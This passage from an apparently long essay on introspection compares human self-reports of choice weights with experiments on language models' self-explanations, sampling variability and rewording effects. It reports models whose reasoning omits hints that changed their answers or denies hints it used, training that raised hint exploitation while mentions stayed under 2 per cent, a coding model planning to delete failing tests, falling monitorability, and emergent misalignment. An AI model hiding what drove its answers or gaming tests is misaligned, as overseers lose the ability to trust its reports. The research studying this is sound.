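Here *x*ᵢ is how much of attribute *i* the option has, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵢ is the attribute weight, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative weight means that the person wants less of the attribute. Here is an invented example with three attributes instead of nine:

| | Weight | Home A | Home B |
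|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen quality | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Traffic nearby | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Value | | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Home A's value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.46. In the model, people usually pick the option with the higher value but sometimes don't, especially when the values are close. The model turns values into probabilities with the same kind of formula that a language model uses to turn scores into next-token probabilities.

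The researchers can see only the choices, so they have to infer the weights from them. If our renter picks home A, she probably doesn't hate traffic enough to give it a weight of −0.8, because home B would then score higher, 0.34 to 0.28. Many sets of weights would still fit that one choice. Over 100 choices between different homes, far fewer sets fit well, and a program finds the one that fits best.

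People also take short cuts. Some decide by a single attribute. Others give equal weight to everything they care about, or note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. If our renter gave all three attributes equal weight, counting traffic as a minus, she would choose home B by 1.1 to 0.5. Including full weighing, there were six possible methods, and the program estimated which one each person used. Only 40 per cent used full weighing. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people look worse at describing their choices than they were.

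Morris and colleagues checked the procedure by running it on simulated people whose weights and methods they had set. It recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right short cuts for more than 80 per cent of the simulated people.

After the choices, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each short cut. Suppose our renter reports weights of 0.7 for size, 0.4 for the kitchen and −0.6 for traffic. These have a correlation of 0.97 with her fitted weights. If she swapped the importance of size and the kitchen, reporting 0.2 and 0.8, the correlation would fall to 0.61.

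The table gives the average correlations. It also shows how well other people did when they tried to work out the same weights.

| | Person who chose | Observer | Chooser named the right method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | about 0.63 | 35% |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | not tested | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | about 0.32 | 47% |

The high figures for homes are partly due to the participants, about half, who had used a single attribute and so only had to remember which one. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films.

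People were much less accurate about the method. More than half of them got at least one of the three shortcuts wrong, though they clearly did better than a random guess, which would be right about one time in six. Someone may know that she cared mostly about size but not whether she compared the homes' actual sizes or just noted which was bigger.

### Whether the choosers knew something private

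Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about why they chose when the real causes were noticeable and plausible, so high accuracy alone wouldn't contradict their view. They discussed earlier research of this kind, in which the weights people reported partly matched those fitted to their choices. But they suspected that outsiders could estimate the weights just as well.

Morris and colleagues tested this with a new group of observers. Each observer watched all 100 of one person's choices, clicked on the same options, and then reported that person's weights and method. The observers were paid more for being more accurate, but the original choosers were not. The choosers still reported the weights more accurately and were somewhat more likely to name the right method. Since the observers saw the same choices, the choosers seem to have had privileged access to part of their decision process.

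The choosers may have relied on memories of past choices rather than observing their own thinking directly. A woman who has moved four times may know that she always regrets a small flat, and could therefore report that she gives size a high weight. Her observer hasn't seen those moves. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the chooser in background did no better. They accept that their experiments don't rule it out.

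Accuracy also varied widely between people, with some participants describing their choices almost perfectly and others doing worse than chance. Morris and colleagues measured reasoning ability, attention and how insightful people thought they were, among other things. None of these reliably predicted accuracy, so people's confidence in their own insight is poor evidence that they have it.

Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to forecast the results. The scientists' average forecast for the weights was a correlation of 0.44, far below the actual figures of 0.80 and 0.86. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average forecast of 0.32. But the scientists' average forecast for the share of people who would name the right method was 36 per cent, which was almost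 exactly right.

### Why the experiments disagree

The two sets of experiments mostly test different things. In the stocking experiment, people made a single choice, and the cause was something they had no reason to think about. In the rental task, people saw every attribute in a table, used the table 100 times and then answered questions about each row. A renter who knows that size mattered to her could still be unaware that she favours whatever is on the right.

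The rental studies could hardly have detected that kind of influence. The researchers randomised which home appeared on which side so that position wouldn't distort the weights, and they excluded anyone who picked the same side more than 80 per cent of the time. The exclusion was a sensible way to remove people who weren't reading the table, but it also means we can't use the high correlations to argue that people would have noticed a position effect.

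A series of 100 choices also lets researchers estimate one person's weights and gives her many chances to notice what she keeps looking for. If someone chooses stockings only once, she has no pattern to notice, and researchers can estimate the effect of position only by comparing many people. Because the method needs only choices and reports, researchers have also used it on language models.

We should therefore trust people more when they say which visible features they cared about than when they deny that something else affected them. A tenant who says she cares twice as much about size as about the kitchen is probably roughly right. If she adds that the agent's accent made no difference, she may be sincere, but her accuracy about size and the kitchen is little reason to believe her about the accent.

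### Doctors and judges

None of these experiments tested doctors diagnosing patients or judges sentencing defendants. Choosing a home or a film is a matter of taste, so people can be wrong only about their own preferences. A doctor, however, can accurately report that she gave most weight to a patient's temperature and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

The closest evidence on professionals is a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein, which Nisbett and Wilson discuss. It covered studies, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, that compared the weights people said they gave to each factor with the weights fitted to their actual decisions. The review found serious discrepancies, though nearly all the studies found at least some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson thought this agreement was weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a psychologist learns in training which test scores indicate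 severe illness and could list roughly the right weights before seeing any patients. They suggested asking a stockbroker what weights the broker at the next desk uses. If his answer predicts his own decisions as well as his self-report does, the self-report shows only that he knows the rules of the trade.

Real cases are also much messier than the rental task. Few judges decide 100 cases that differ only in nine measured ways. A doctor may respond to a patient's colour or tone of voice without listing either, and a researcher who leaves them out of the model will get the wrong weights. Morris and colleagues warn that influences may be harder to notice when nobody has set them out in a table, and that people may prefer not to know about or admit their social biases. A judge has more reason than a renter to be careful about her reasons, but also to deny that a defendant's race affected the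 sentence.

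## Experiments on whether language models can report why they answered

Psychologists usually have to infer what influenced a person's choice, so the rental studies needed 100 choices from each participant. With a language model, researchers can introduce the influence themselves and then check whether the model reports it. They have put hints in the prompt, trained new preferences into the weights, and altered the model's activations while it answered.

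### Hints in the prompt

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question in chemistry. We start a new conversation, ask the same question and add that a professor thinks the answer is A. The model now answers A, but its chain of thought covers only the chemistry. If we have ruled out random sampling as the cause, the professor's opinion changed the answer and the chain of thought left it out, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers left out the position of the stockings when explaining their choice.

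In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether language models can report why they answered as they did. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) says that some of their prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others contained a pattern in the position of the answers. These additions changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) adds that in later experiments, reasoning models sometimes wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

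Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a visual pattern and an answer in the question's metadata. For the questions where the hint changed the model's answer, they measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged it. The rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that acknowledged it.

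Training the models to get more answers right improved these rates only modestly before they levelled off. In another experiment, models learned through training to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent) and hints that invited them to agree with the user (53.9 per cent). Young had expected them to be least open about hints in metadata and hints about how a program would grade the answer.

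We shouldn't read too much into small differences between these figures, because they depend on what is counted as an acknowledgement. For example, it's unclear whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint if it says "the professor suggests A" and then argues for A on other grounds. When Young applied three automated methods of judging this to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that invited agreement with the user, some of the methods agreed with each other hardly more often than they would by chance.

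Many users read only the final answer, which is even less informative. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two texts for the same 12 models in 10,506 cases where the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and finds that they diverged in 55.4 per cent of them. The figure ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 93 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. The models may have given some of these wrong answers even without the hint.

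Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that the models mention the professor more often in their reasoning because it typically runs to thousands of tokens, while a short answer has room for little more than the chemistry. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint.

### What a missing hint means

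*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to reconsider option A and find a good argument it had missed. The chain of thought then gives the argument that produced the answer but omits what prompted the model to reconsider. This explanation might satisfy a chemistry student, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to know whether the model gives in to authority, since the model might have found an equally good argument for B if the professor had preferred B.

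We can also test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model reaches the same answer after we corrupt a crucial step, it probably wasn't relying on that step. They found that models relied on their written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

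How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. A single faithfulness score for DeepSeek-R1 would therefore depend mostly on which hints the tester chose.

These experiments show that a fluent chain of thought can leave out something that changed the answer. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because researchers pick influences that are easy to add and remove. Some ordinary prompts contain similar influences, such as a user's statement of which answer she hopes for. Answers to other prompts may depend on the order of two options or on wording that nobody has thought to test. Young notes that Arcuschin and colleagues found frequent unfaithful reasoning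 even without planted hints.

An incomplete chain of thought can still help a supervisor catch bad behaviour. If a coding model writes that it will delete the failing tests, the supervisor can stop it without knowing everything that led to the plan. Researchers call this usefulness "monitorability". In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially less monitorable than earlier models, as Gizmodo noted.

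### Preferences trained into the weights

In a hint test, a model may leave out the professor's opinion because nobody asked about it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), including Adam Morris from the rental studies, instead asked models directly how much each factor counted in their choices, in *Self-Interpretability*. They adapted a method from *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), in which Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to have a broad tendency, such as taking risks, and then asked the models to describe it. Plunkett and colleagues wanted more detail, so they compared the weights a model reported with the weights fitted to its choices.

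The researchers began by giving two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. For each character, they gave five attributes of the options random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models further on 50 of each character's choices, without stating the weights.

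To see what the models had learned, the researchers gave them 50 new choices for each character and fitted weights to their decisions. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice as Macbeth and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, since those weren't in the conversation.

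After the extra training, GPT-4o's reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights fitted to its choices. Before the training, its reports had correlated with those same weights at only 0.10, so common sense about what matters in a flat or a refrigerator can't explain the result.

The researchers then trained the models on examples of accurate reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation for GPT-4o rose to 0.74. Accuracy also improved for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean. The models had not been taught any preferences for these characters, so they had to rely on their existing associations. The table compares these results with the human ones.

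| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | Without training on reports | After training on reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instilled preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instilled preferences | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, existing preferences | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, existing preferences | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| People choosing homes | 0.80 and 0.86 | not tested |
| People choosing films | 0.57 | not tested |

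Plunkett and colleagues suggest that trained models report their weights about as accurately as people do. The figures are close but not quite comparable, because the human figures average a separate correlation for each person, while the model figures pool all the attributes of all 100 characters into one correlation. The choice of method can make a large difference to the result.

Suppose a model's actual weights for three attributes are 10, 20 and 30 for both Macbeth and Thor. It reports 10, 20 and 30 for Macbeth, but 60, 70 and 80 for Thor. Each set of reports has a correlation of 1 with the actual weights, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. If we pool the six pairs, the correlation falls to 0.31. With other numbers, pooling could raise the correlation instead, so we can't correct for the pooling without the original data.

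The tasks differ too. Many of the renters had relied on a single attribute, and all of them could remember the choices they had just made. The models had no such record, but those in the right-hand column had been trained on dozens of correct reports, while the renters had no practice. The renters also described their own preferences, whereas the models described those of fictional characters, which the researchers had recently trained into them.

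The models' reports also don't establish privileged access. Morris and colleagues compared each renter with an observer who had watched all her choices, but the untrained GPT-4o had seen none of the trained model's choices, so it was more like someone guessing a stranger's taste in flats. An outsider with a record of the choices could do much better. The researchers' standard of accuracy was such an outsider's estimate, because they had fitted the weights to the choices with a fairly simple statistical program.

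The results for existing preferences are harder to interpret. If a model chooses large flats and reports that size matters a lot, both the choice and the report may come from its general knowledge that people like space. Random weights ruled this out for Macbeth's flats, but nothing similar does so for Valjean's cereal. The same problem arose with the stockbrokers, who might have listed the rules of their trade.

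Plunkett and colleagues are cautious about explaining how the models produce accurate reports. A model may draw on the process that makes its choices. Or the training on Macbeth's choices may have had two separate effects, making the model choose low ceilings and making it describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings. In that case, the description would be true but wouldn't depend on how the model was choosing at the time, so it might stay the same even if later training changed the choices.

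### Explanations when behaviour changes

In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues studied what happens to a model's explanations when its behaviour changes. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, a small language model that anyone can download. They asked it questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" Researchers can check the reply by asking the original question again without the hint.

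They used this method to build a set of correct explanations for the original model, then trained the model to give them. Training on explanations can also change how a model answers ordinary questions, so they added a penalty for such changes. The training minimised

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

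The first term is the error on the explanations, where *q* is a question about the hint and *e* is the explanation that was correct for the original model, *M*₀. The second term measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, *M*, have moved from those of *M*₀ when it answers an ordinary question *x*. The number λ sets the weight of the second term.

The penalty reduced the changes in behaviour but didn't eliminate them. Sometimes the original model switched from B to A because of a hint, while the trained model answered B with or without the hint. The training examples then taught the model to say that removing the hint would change its answer, which was no longer true.

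When the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model's explanations mostly fitted the new behaviour. They did so 79 per cent of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions and 82 per cent for moral judgements of Reddit stories, where the model had to say whether telling the story in the first person affected its verdict. The figure was only 63 per cent for refusals, where the model had to say whether a user's stated role, such as fiction writer, affected its willingness to help.

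Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues think the training examples have to stay roughly true of the model while it learns, but one of their experiments, which varied the speed of training, suggests that this isn't the full explanation. They also found that when they trained the model on other material that changed its behaviour, its explanations changed to match, even though they never updated the examples of correct explanations.

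This is evidence that the model had not just memorised a description of itself. It also fits a test in which the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another. Copies that had a large effect on the model's answer tended to have a large effect on its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with about 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty.

A model could pass these tests by working out what it would answer with and without the hint, then reporting the difference. Such a report would be useful and might well be accurate, but it would show only that the hint mattered, not how. The questions also name the hint. A lender could ask a model trained this way whether an applicant's zip code affected its decision, but the lender would first have to suspect that it did.

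### A model and its near twin

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compares a model with another that is almost identical to it, which none of the experiments above does. It uses 21 downloadable models and a task where researchers can read the right answer from the model's own probabilities.

Take the sentences "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". We can ask a model which is better English, or we can leave the question out and work out how probable the model makes each sentence. Its preference for the first sentence, *S*₁, over the second, *S*₂, is

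$$\Delta = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

A model that could report its own preferences should favour the same sentence when asked, and favour it strongly when Δ is large. But any competent model will favour "The dogs bark", so agreement on an easy pair doesn't show self-knowledge. Song and colleagues therefore focused on 294 pairs where the models or methods disagreed often enough to be informative.

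They then tested whether a model's replies predicted its own Δ values better than those of a similar model. Some pairs of models differed only in their random initial weights. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match the other model's, even after accounting for how similar the two models are.

A model's replies were no better a guide to its own probabilities than its similarity to other models would predict. The correlation between the replies and those probabilities never exceeded 0.25. In a second experiment, models chose between two possible next words in passages that ranged from news articles to random strings of words. Their replies again showed no advantage beyond what similarity between models would predict.

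The models did well on the grammar task by either method, so they could interpret the questions. They seem to use partly different knowledge when writing sentences than when judging them. People may do this too, since fluent speakers can be very bad at explaining their own grammar.

Song and colleagues accept that a different task or a larger commercial model might give a positive result. They also suspect that some earlier evidence for privileged access, in which models predicted their own outputs better than other models did, came from comparing models that weren't similar enough. Their test is harder than the one the renters passed because it compares very similar models. The observers in the rental study were different people with their own tastes, and nobody has compared a renter with a nearly identical person.

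### Which reports count as introspection

Some of the disagreement is about what "introspection" should mean. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes calling a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model, and if that state or mechanism helped cause the report. This definition doesn't require the model to be conscious, or to know anything that an outsider couldn't find out.

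Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the definition with two conversations with Google's Gemini models. In one, the model wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which included reading the poem aloud several times, something it had no way of doing. The description resembles what human poets say about their work, and Comșa and Shanahan think imitation is by far the most likely explanation. A few of the other steps, such as settling on a rhyme scheme early, could loosely correspond to processes in the network, but we have no evidence that those processes caused the description.

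The other conversation was about temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. The model can't look this number up. When Comșa and Shanahan told Gemini Pro 1.0 that it had such a setting and asked whether it was high or low, the model described its recent replies as consistent and unadventurous and, from that, correctly estimated that the setting was low. At a high setting, the same prompt produced a rambling and inaccurate reply. Comșa and Shanahan count the correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature shaped the text that led to the estimate.

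A reader of the same conversation could have made the same estimate, so the model showed no privileged access to its own states. People sometimes learn about themselves this way, as when someone notices that she has been snapping at everyone and realises she is tired, but this is not what most people mean by looking inward.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard that the temperature report would fail. A report must be accurate and depend on the state it describes. It must also draw on that state inside the network, without relying on text the model has already written, and the model must have registered the state in some way before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate a network until it produces the word "love" while it is completing the sentence "I am thinking about", the sentence is true but doesn't show that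 the model registered the state first.

### Concepts injected into the activations

Lindsey, of Anthropic, tested whether Claude models notice when a concept is added to their activations. To find the pattern for "bread", for instance, he recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern to its activations while it replied.

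A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before using the word. The last condition matters because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it. One model denied noticing anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" while describing its current state and remarked that this was odd, having noticed the concept by reading its own output.

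Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with the layer and injection strength that worked best. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and neither did the other publicly released Claude models. Some unreleased versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, raised many false alarms. Models that had completed only the first stage of training also raised many, and none of those did better overall than a model that never detected anything.

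Failures were often strange. In one, a model injected with the concept "ocean" denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections could make a model babble about the concept or produce garbled text. To check whether injections simply made models more likely to say yes, Lindsey also asked unrelated questions where the right answer was no. The injections didn't increase the number of yes answers.

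Another experiment by Lindsey resembled the card trick in the choice blindness study. He put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model answered that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations preceding the word, the model answered that it was intentional. The model's account of what it had meant therefore depended partly on its earlier activations.

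### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large downloadable models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither reported one in a few dozen trials without an injection. But they named the right concept much less often, at most about 14 per cent of the time for Qwen and 13 per cent for Llama.

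Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models could partly detect the injected concept, we might expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "cake" when the answer was "bread".

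Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't tell what it is. When a model does name the right concept, this is because the injection is still pushing it towards that word. Several further results support this view:

- When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often.
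- When they placed the concept word earlier in the conversation, naming improved more than detection did. At one layer, the rate of correct naming in Qwen rose from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, but correct ones took longer, up to about 43 words on average for one layer.

They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. On that comparison, the model does detect that something has happened, but makes up a plausible explanation of what it was.

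Even the evidence for detection is weaker than the headline rates suggest. At many layers, an injected Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, with a strong injection, it said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3 per cent of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald think that some genuine detection remains at the better layers, because the rate was higher when Qwen was asked about its own injection than for any of these other questions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) relays another argument for detection. A pattern for bread could directly cause a model to say "bread", but it has no obvious connection to the idea of having received an injection.

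Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs that a model can also partly identify the content of an injected concept. They injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a smaller Qwen model, which usually denied that this had happened. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information in the model's guesses about which concept had been injected also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If the nine concepts were equally likely, perfect identification would take about 3.2 bits.

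Lederman and Mahowald reply that this method can't easily separate recognising a concept from being more likely to say it. The increase after reading the document also suggests that a model may deny noticing anything only because the prompt failed to draw out a signal that was there, so we can't treat its denial as evidence that nothing happened.

Injection experiments give researchers unusually good control over one internal cause, but that cause is foreign to the network. When a model recommends one flat over another, nobody has inserted anything. The recommendation comes from thousands of activations that are all normal for that prompt, and an ability to detect abnormal activations might not help the model report which normal ones mattered. The ability may also depend on the model being told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without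 explaining the experiment, only two of its 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

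## Measurements of why answers are hard to foresee, in models and in people

Even if a model could report its reasons perfectly, its answers would still surprise us. A report made beforehand could not include the result of a random draw, and an accurate account of one answer may not tell us how the model would respond if the question were worded differently. Some of this unpredictability comes from chance, and the rest comes from rules that the model follows but nobody knows.

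### Random draws

Suppose a model writes an answer of 50 tokens and, whatever it has written so far, the likeliest next token always has a probability of 0.9. The likeliest complete answer takes that token every time, so its probability is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5 per cent. Our best guess at the whole text would nearly always be wrong, even though we would be right about most of the individual steps. On average, an answer departs from the likeliest token five times.

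Many of these differences don't matter. If you ask a model whether to take a job, hundreds of differently worded answers might all recommend it. We usually want to foresee the recommendation, and repetition can show how much that varies. If the model recommends the job in 90 of 100 separate runs, we can estimate the probability at 90 per cent, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

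or three percentage points. With 10,000 runs, the error falls to 0.3 points. But the next run is still a gamble. Someone who always predicts a yes will be wrong about one time in ten, however many runs she has seen.

### Rounding

Users can turn the random draw off by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software pick the highest-scoring token every time. Identical prompts can still produce different answers. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that engineers at the company sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

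All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 answers gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is the rounding mentioned earlier. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,000 + 8 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, so the difference is tiny, but it is enough to change the answer when two tokens have almost equal scores.

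The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Many engineers had blamed the order in which a chip's parallel processors happen to finish, but Thinking Machines pointed out that running the same large multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. When its engineers rewrote the relevant code so that the number of requests no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

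The customer can't see how busy the server is, so the variation is random to her. An operator who recorded every batch of requests could in principle reproduce each answer. Randomness in this sense is relative to a person, as opacity is in Humphreys's definition.

### Changing the wording

A user who rewords a question may get a different answer because of the wording rather than chance. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight fairly small downloadable models on 500 problems from each of three standard tests. A language model reworded every problem, for example by making it more polite or addressing it to an artist. Another model discarded any version whose correct answer had changed, leaving about 20 versions per problem.

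One problem was to add up the given thicknesses of four books on a shelf, which total 188 mm. Microsoft's Phi-4 model got it right in the original wording, the polite version and the version for artists. When the problem was reworded as a series of smaller questions, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information.

The table shows results for school mathematics problems.

| Percentage of problems | Right in every wording | Right in the original wording | Right in at least one wording |
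|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0 | 94.8 | 99.0 |
| Phi-4 | 38.2 | 93.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 | 82.6 | 97.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 | 48.4 | 91.2 |

Across all models and tests, the average gap between the first and last columns was 74.7 percentage points. The gap is large partly because the first column sets a very demanding standard, so it does not show that wording matters more than knowledge. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each wording right would get 20 in a row right only 36 per cent of the time. Phi-4's 38 per cent is therefore compatible with most rewordings barely reducing its accuracy.

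Thakur and colleagues also found that the strongest models lost far more from rewording than they gained, partly because a model that starts at 94.8 per cent can gain at most 5.2 points. They ran the models at a temperature of 0 to exclude random variation, but this setting doesn't guarantee identical output, as the Feynman answers show, and they collected only one answer per wording. They also didn't have people check that the rewordings kept the meaning. When they used other models to write and check the rewordings and mark the answers, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9 to as low as 34 per cent.

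Changes to a prompt that readers would consider meaningless can also affect a model's answers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that changing only things like spacing, capital letters and separators moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 points, and adds that larger models have had the problem too. Rewording can also change the character of the output in open-ended tasks, where there may be no right answer. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of models' writing on a ten-point scale. Mistral Large 4, the model most affected by rewording, averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five paraphrases.

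Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found evidence that models have somewhat stable views, even though their answers depend this much on wording. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields, including deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease. They asked about each case in 16 ways, which included requesting a probability, requesting a decision, and offering a bet at stated odds.

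For each case, they used some of the model's answers to infer a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief that, say, the patient has the disease. They then predicted its other answers from *z*. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability *P* of a yes was given by

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here *a* and *b* belong to the prompt and stay the same for every patient. If *b* is large, the model switches sharply from no to yes once *z* passes a threshold. For the most capable models, *z* alone accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the other answers, but it accounted for much less in weaker models.

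These results are compatible with those of Thakur and colleagues, who counted a problem as a failure if the model answered any one of about 20 versions wrongly. Smolin and Wilder measured how well they could predict answers overall and tested more capable models. A model can be largely consistent and still fail on an occasional phrase, which is a problem for anyone who has to predict which one.

### Long tasks

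A model that works on its own for an hour may take hundreds of steps, each depending on the ones before. Suppose every step succeeds with a probability of 0.99 and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If each step of a task succeeds with a probability of 0.99, the chance of completing every step falls below one half after 69 steps. If the probability is 0.999, the chance is still about 90 per cent after 100 steps and stays above one half for almost 700. A reduction in the error rate that would be hard to notice in short tests can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

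Real tasks are more forgiving because a model that writes a faulty program can run it, see the error and try again. If it fixes nine of every ten mistakes, a success rate of 0.99 per step is as good as 0.999 without repairs. But mistakes can make later mistakes more likely, since everything the model writes becomes input for the next step. To forecast the result of a long task, we need to know how often the model makes mistakes and how often it fixes them.

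Small differences also add up when nothing goes wrong. The answers about Feynman split into two versions at the 103rd token, and there were 80 versions by the 1,000th. We could have predicted the first hundred tokens perfectly, but our best guess at the full text would have been right less than 8 per cent of the time.

### Training with unexpected effects

Training on one kind of task can change how a model behaves on others. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad output starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident.

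Researchers trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. None of the examples included a warning that the code was unsafe. As in their earlier work on risk-taking, the researchers wanted to know whether the model could describe what it had learned. It rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, which was reasonable, and its alignment with human values at only 40.

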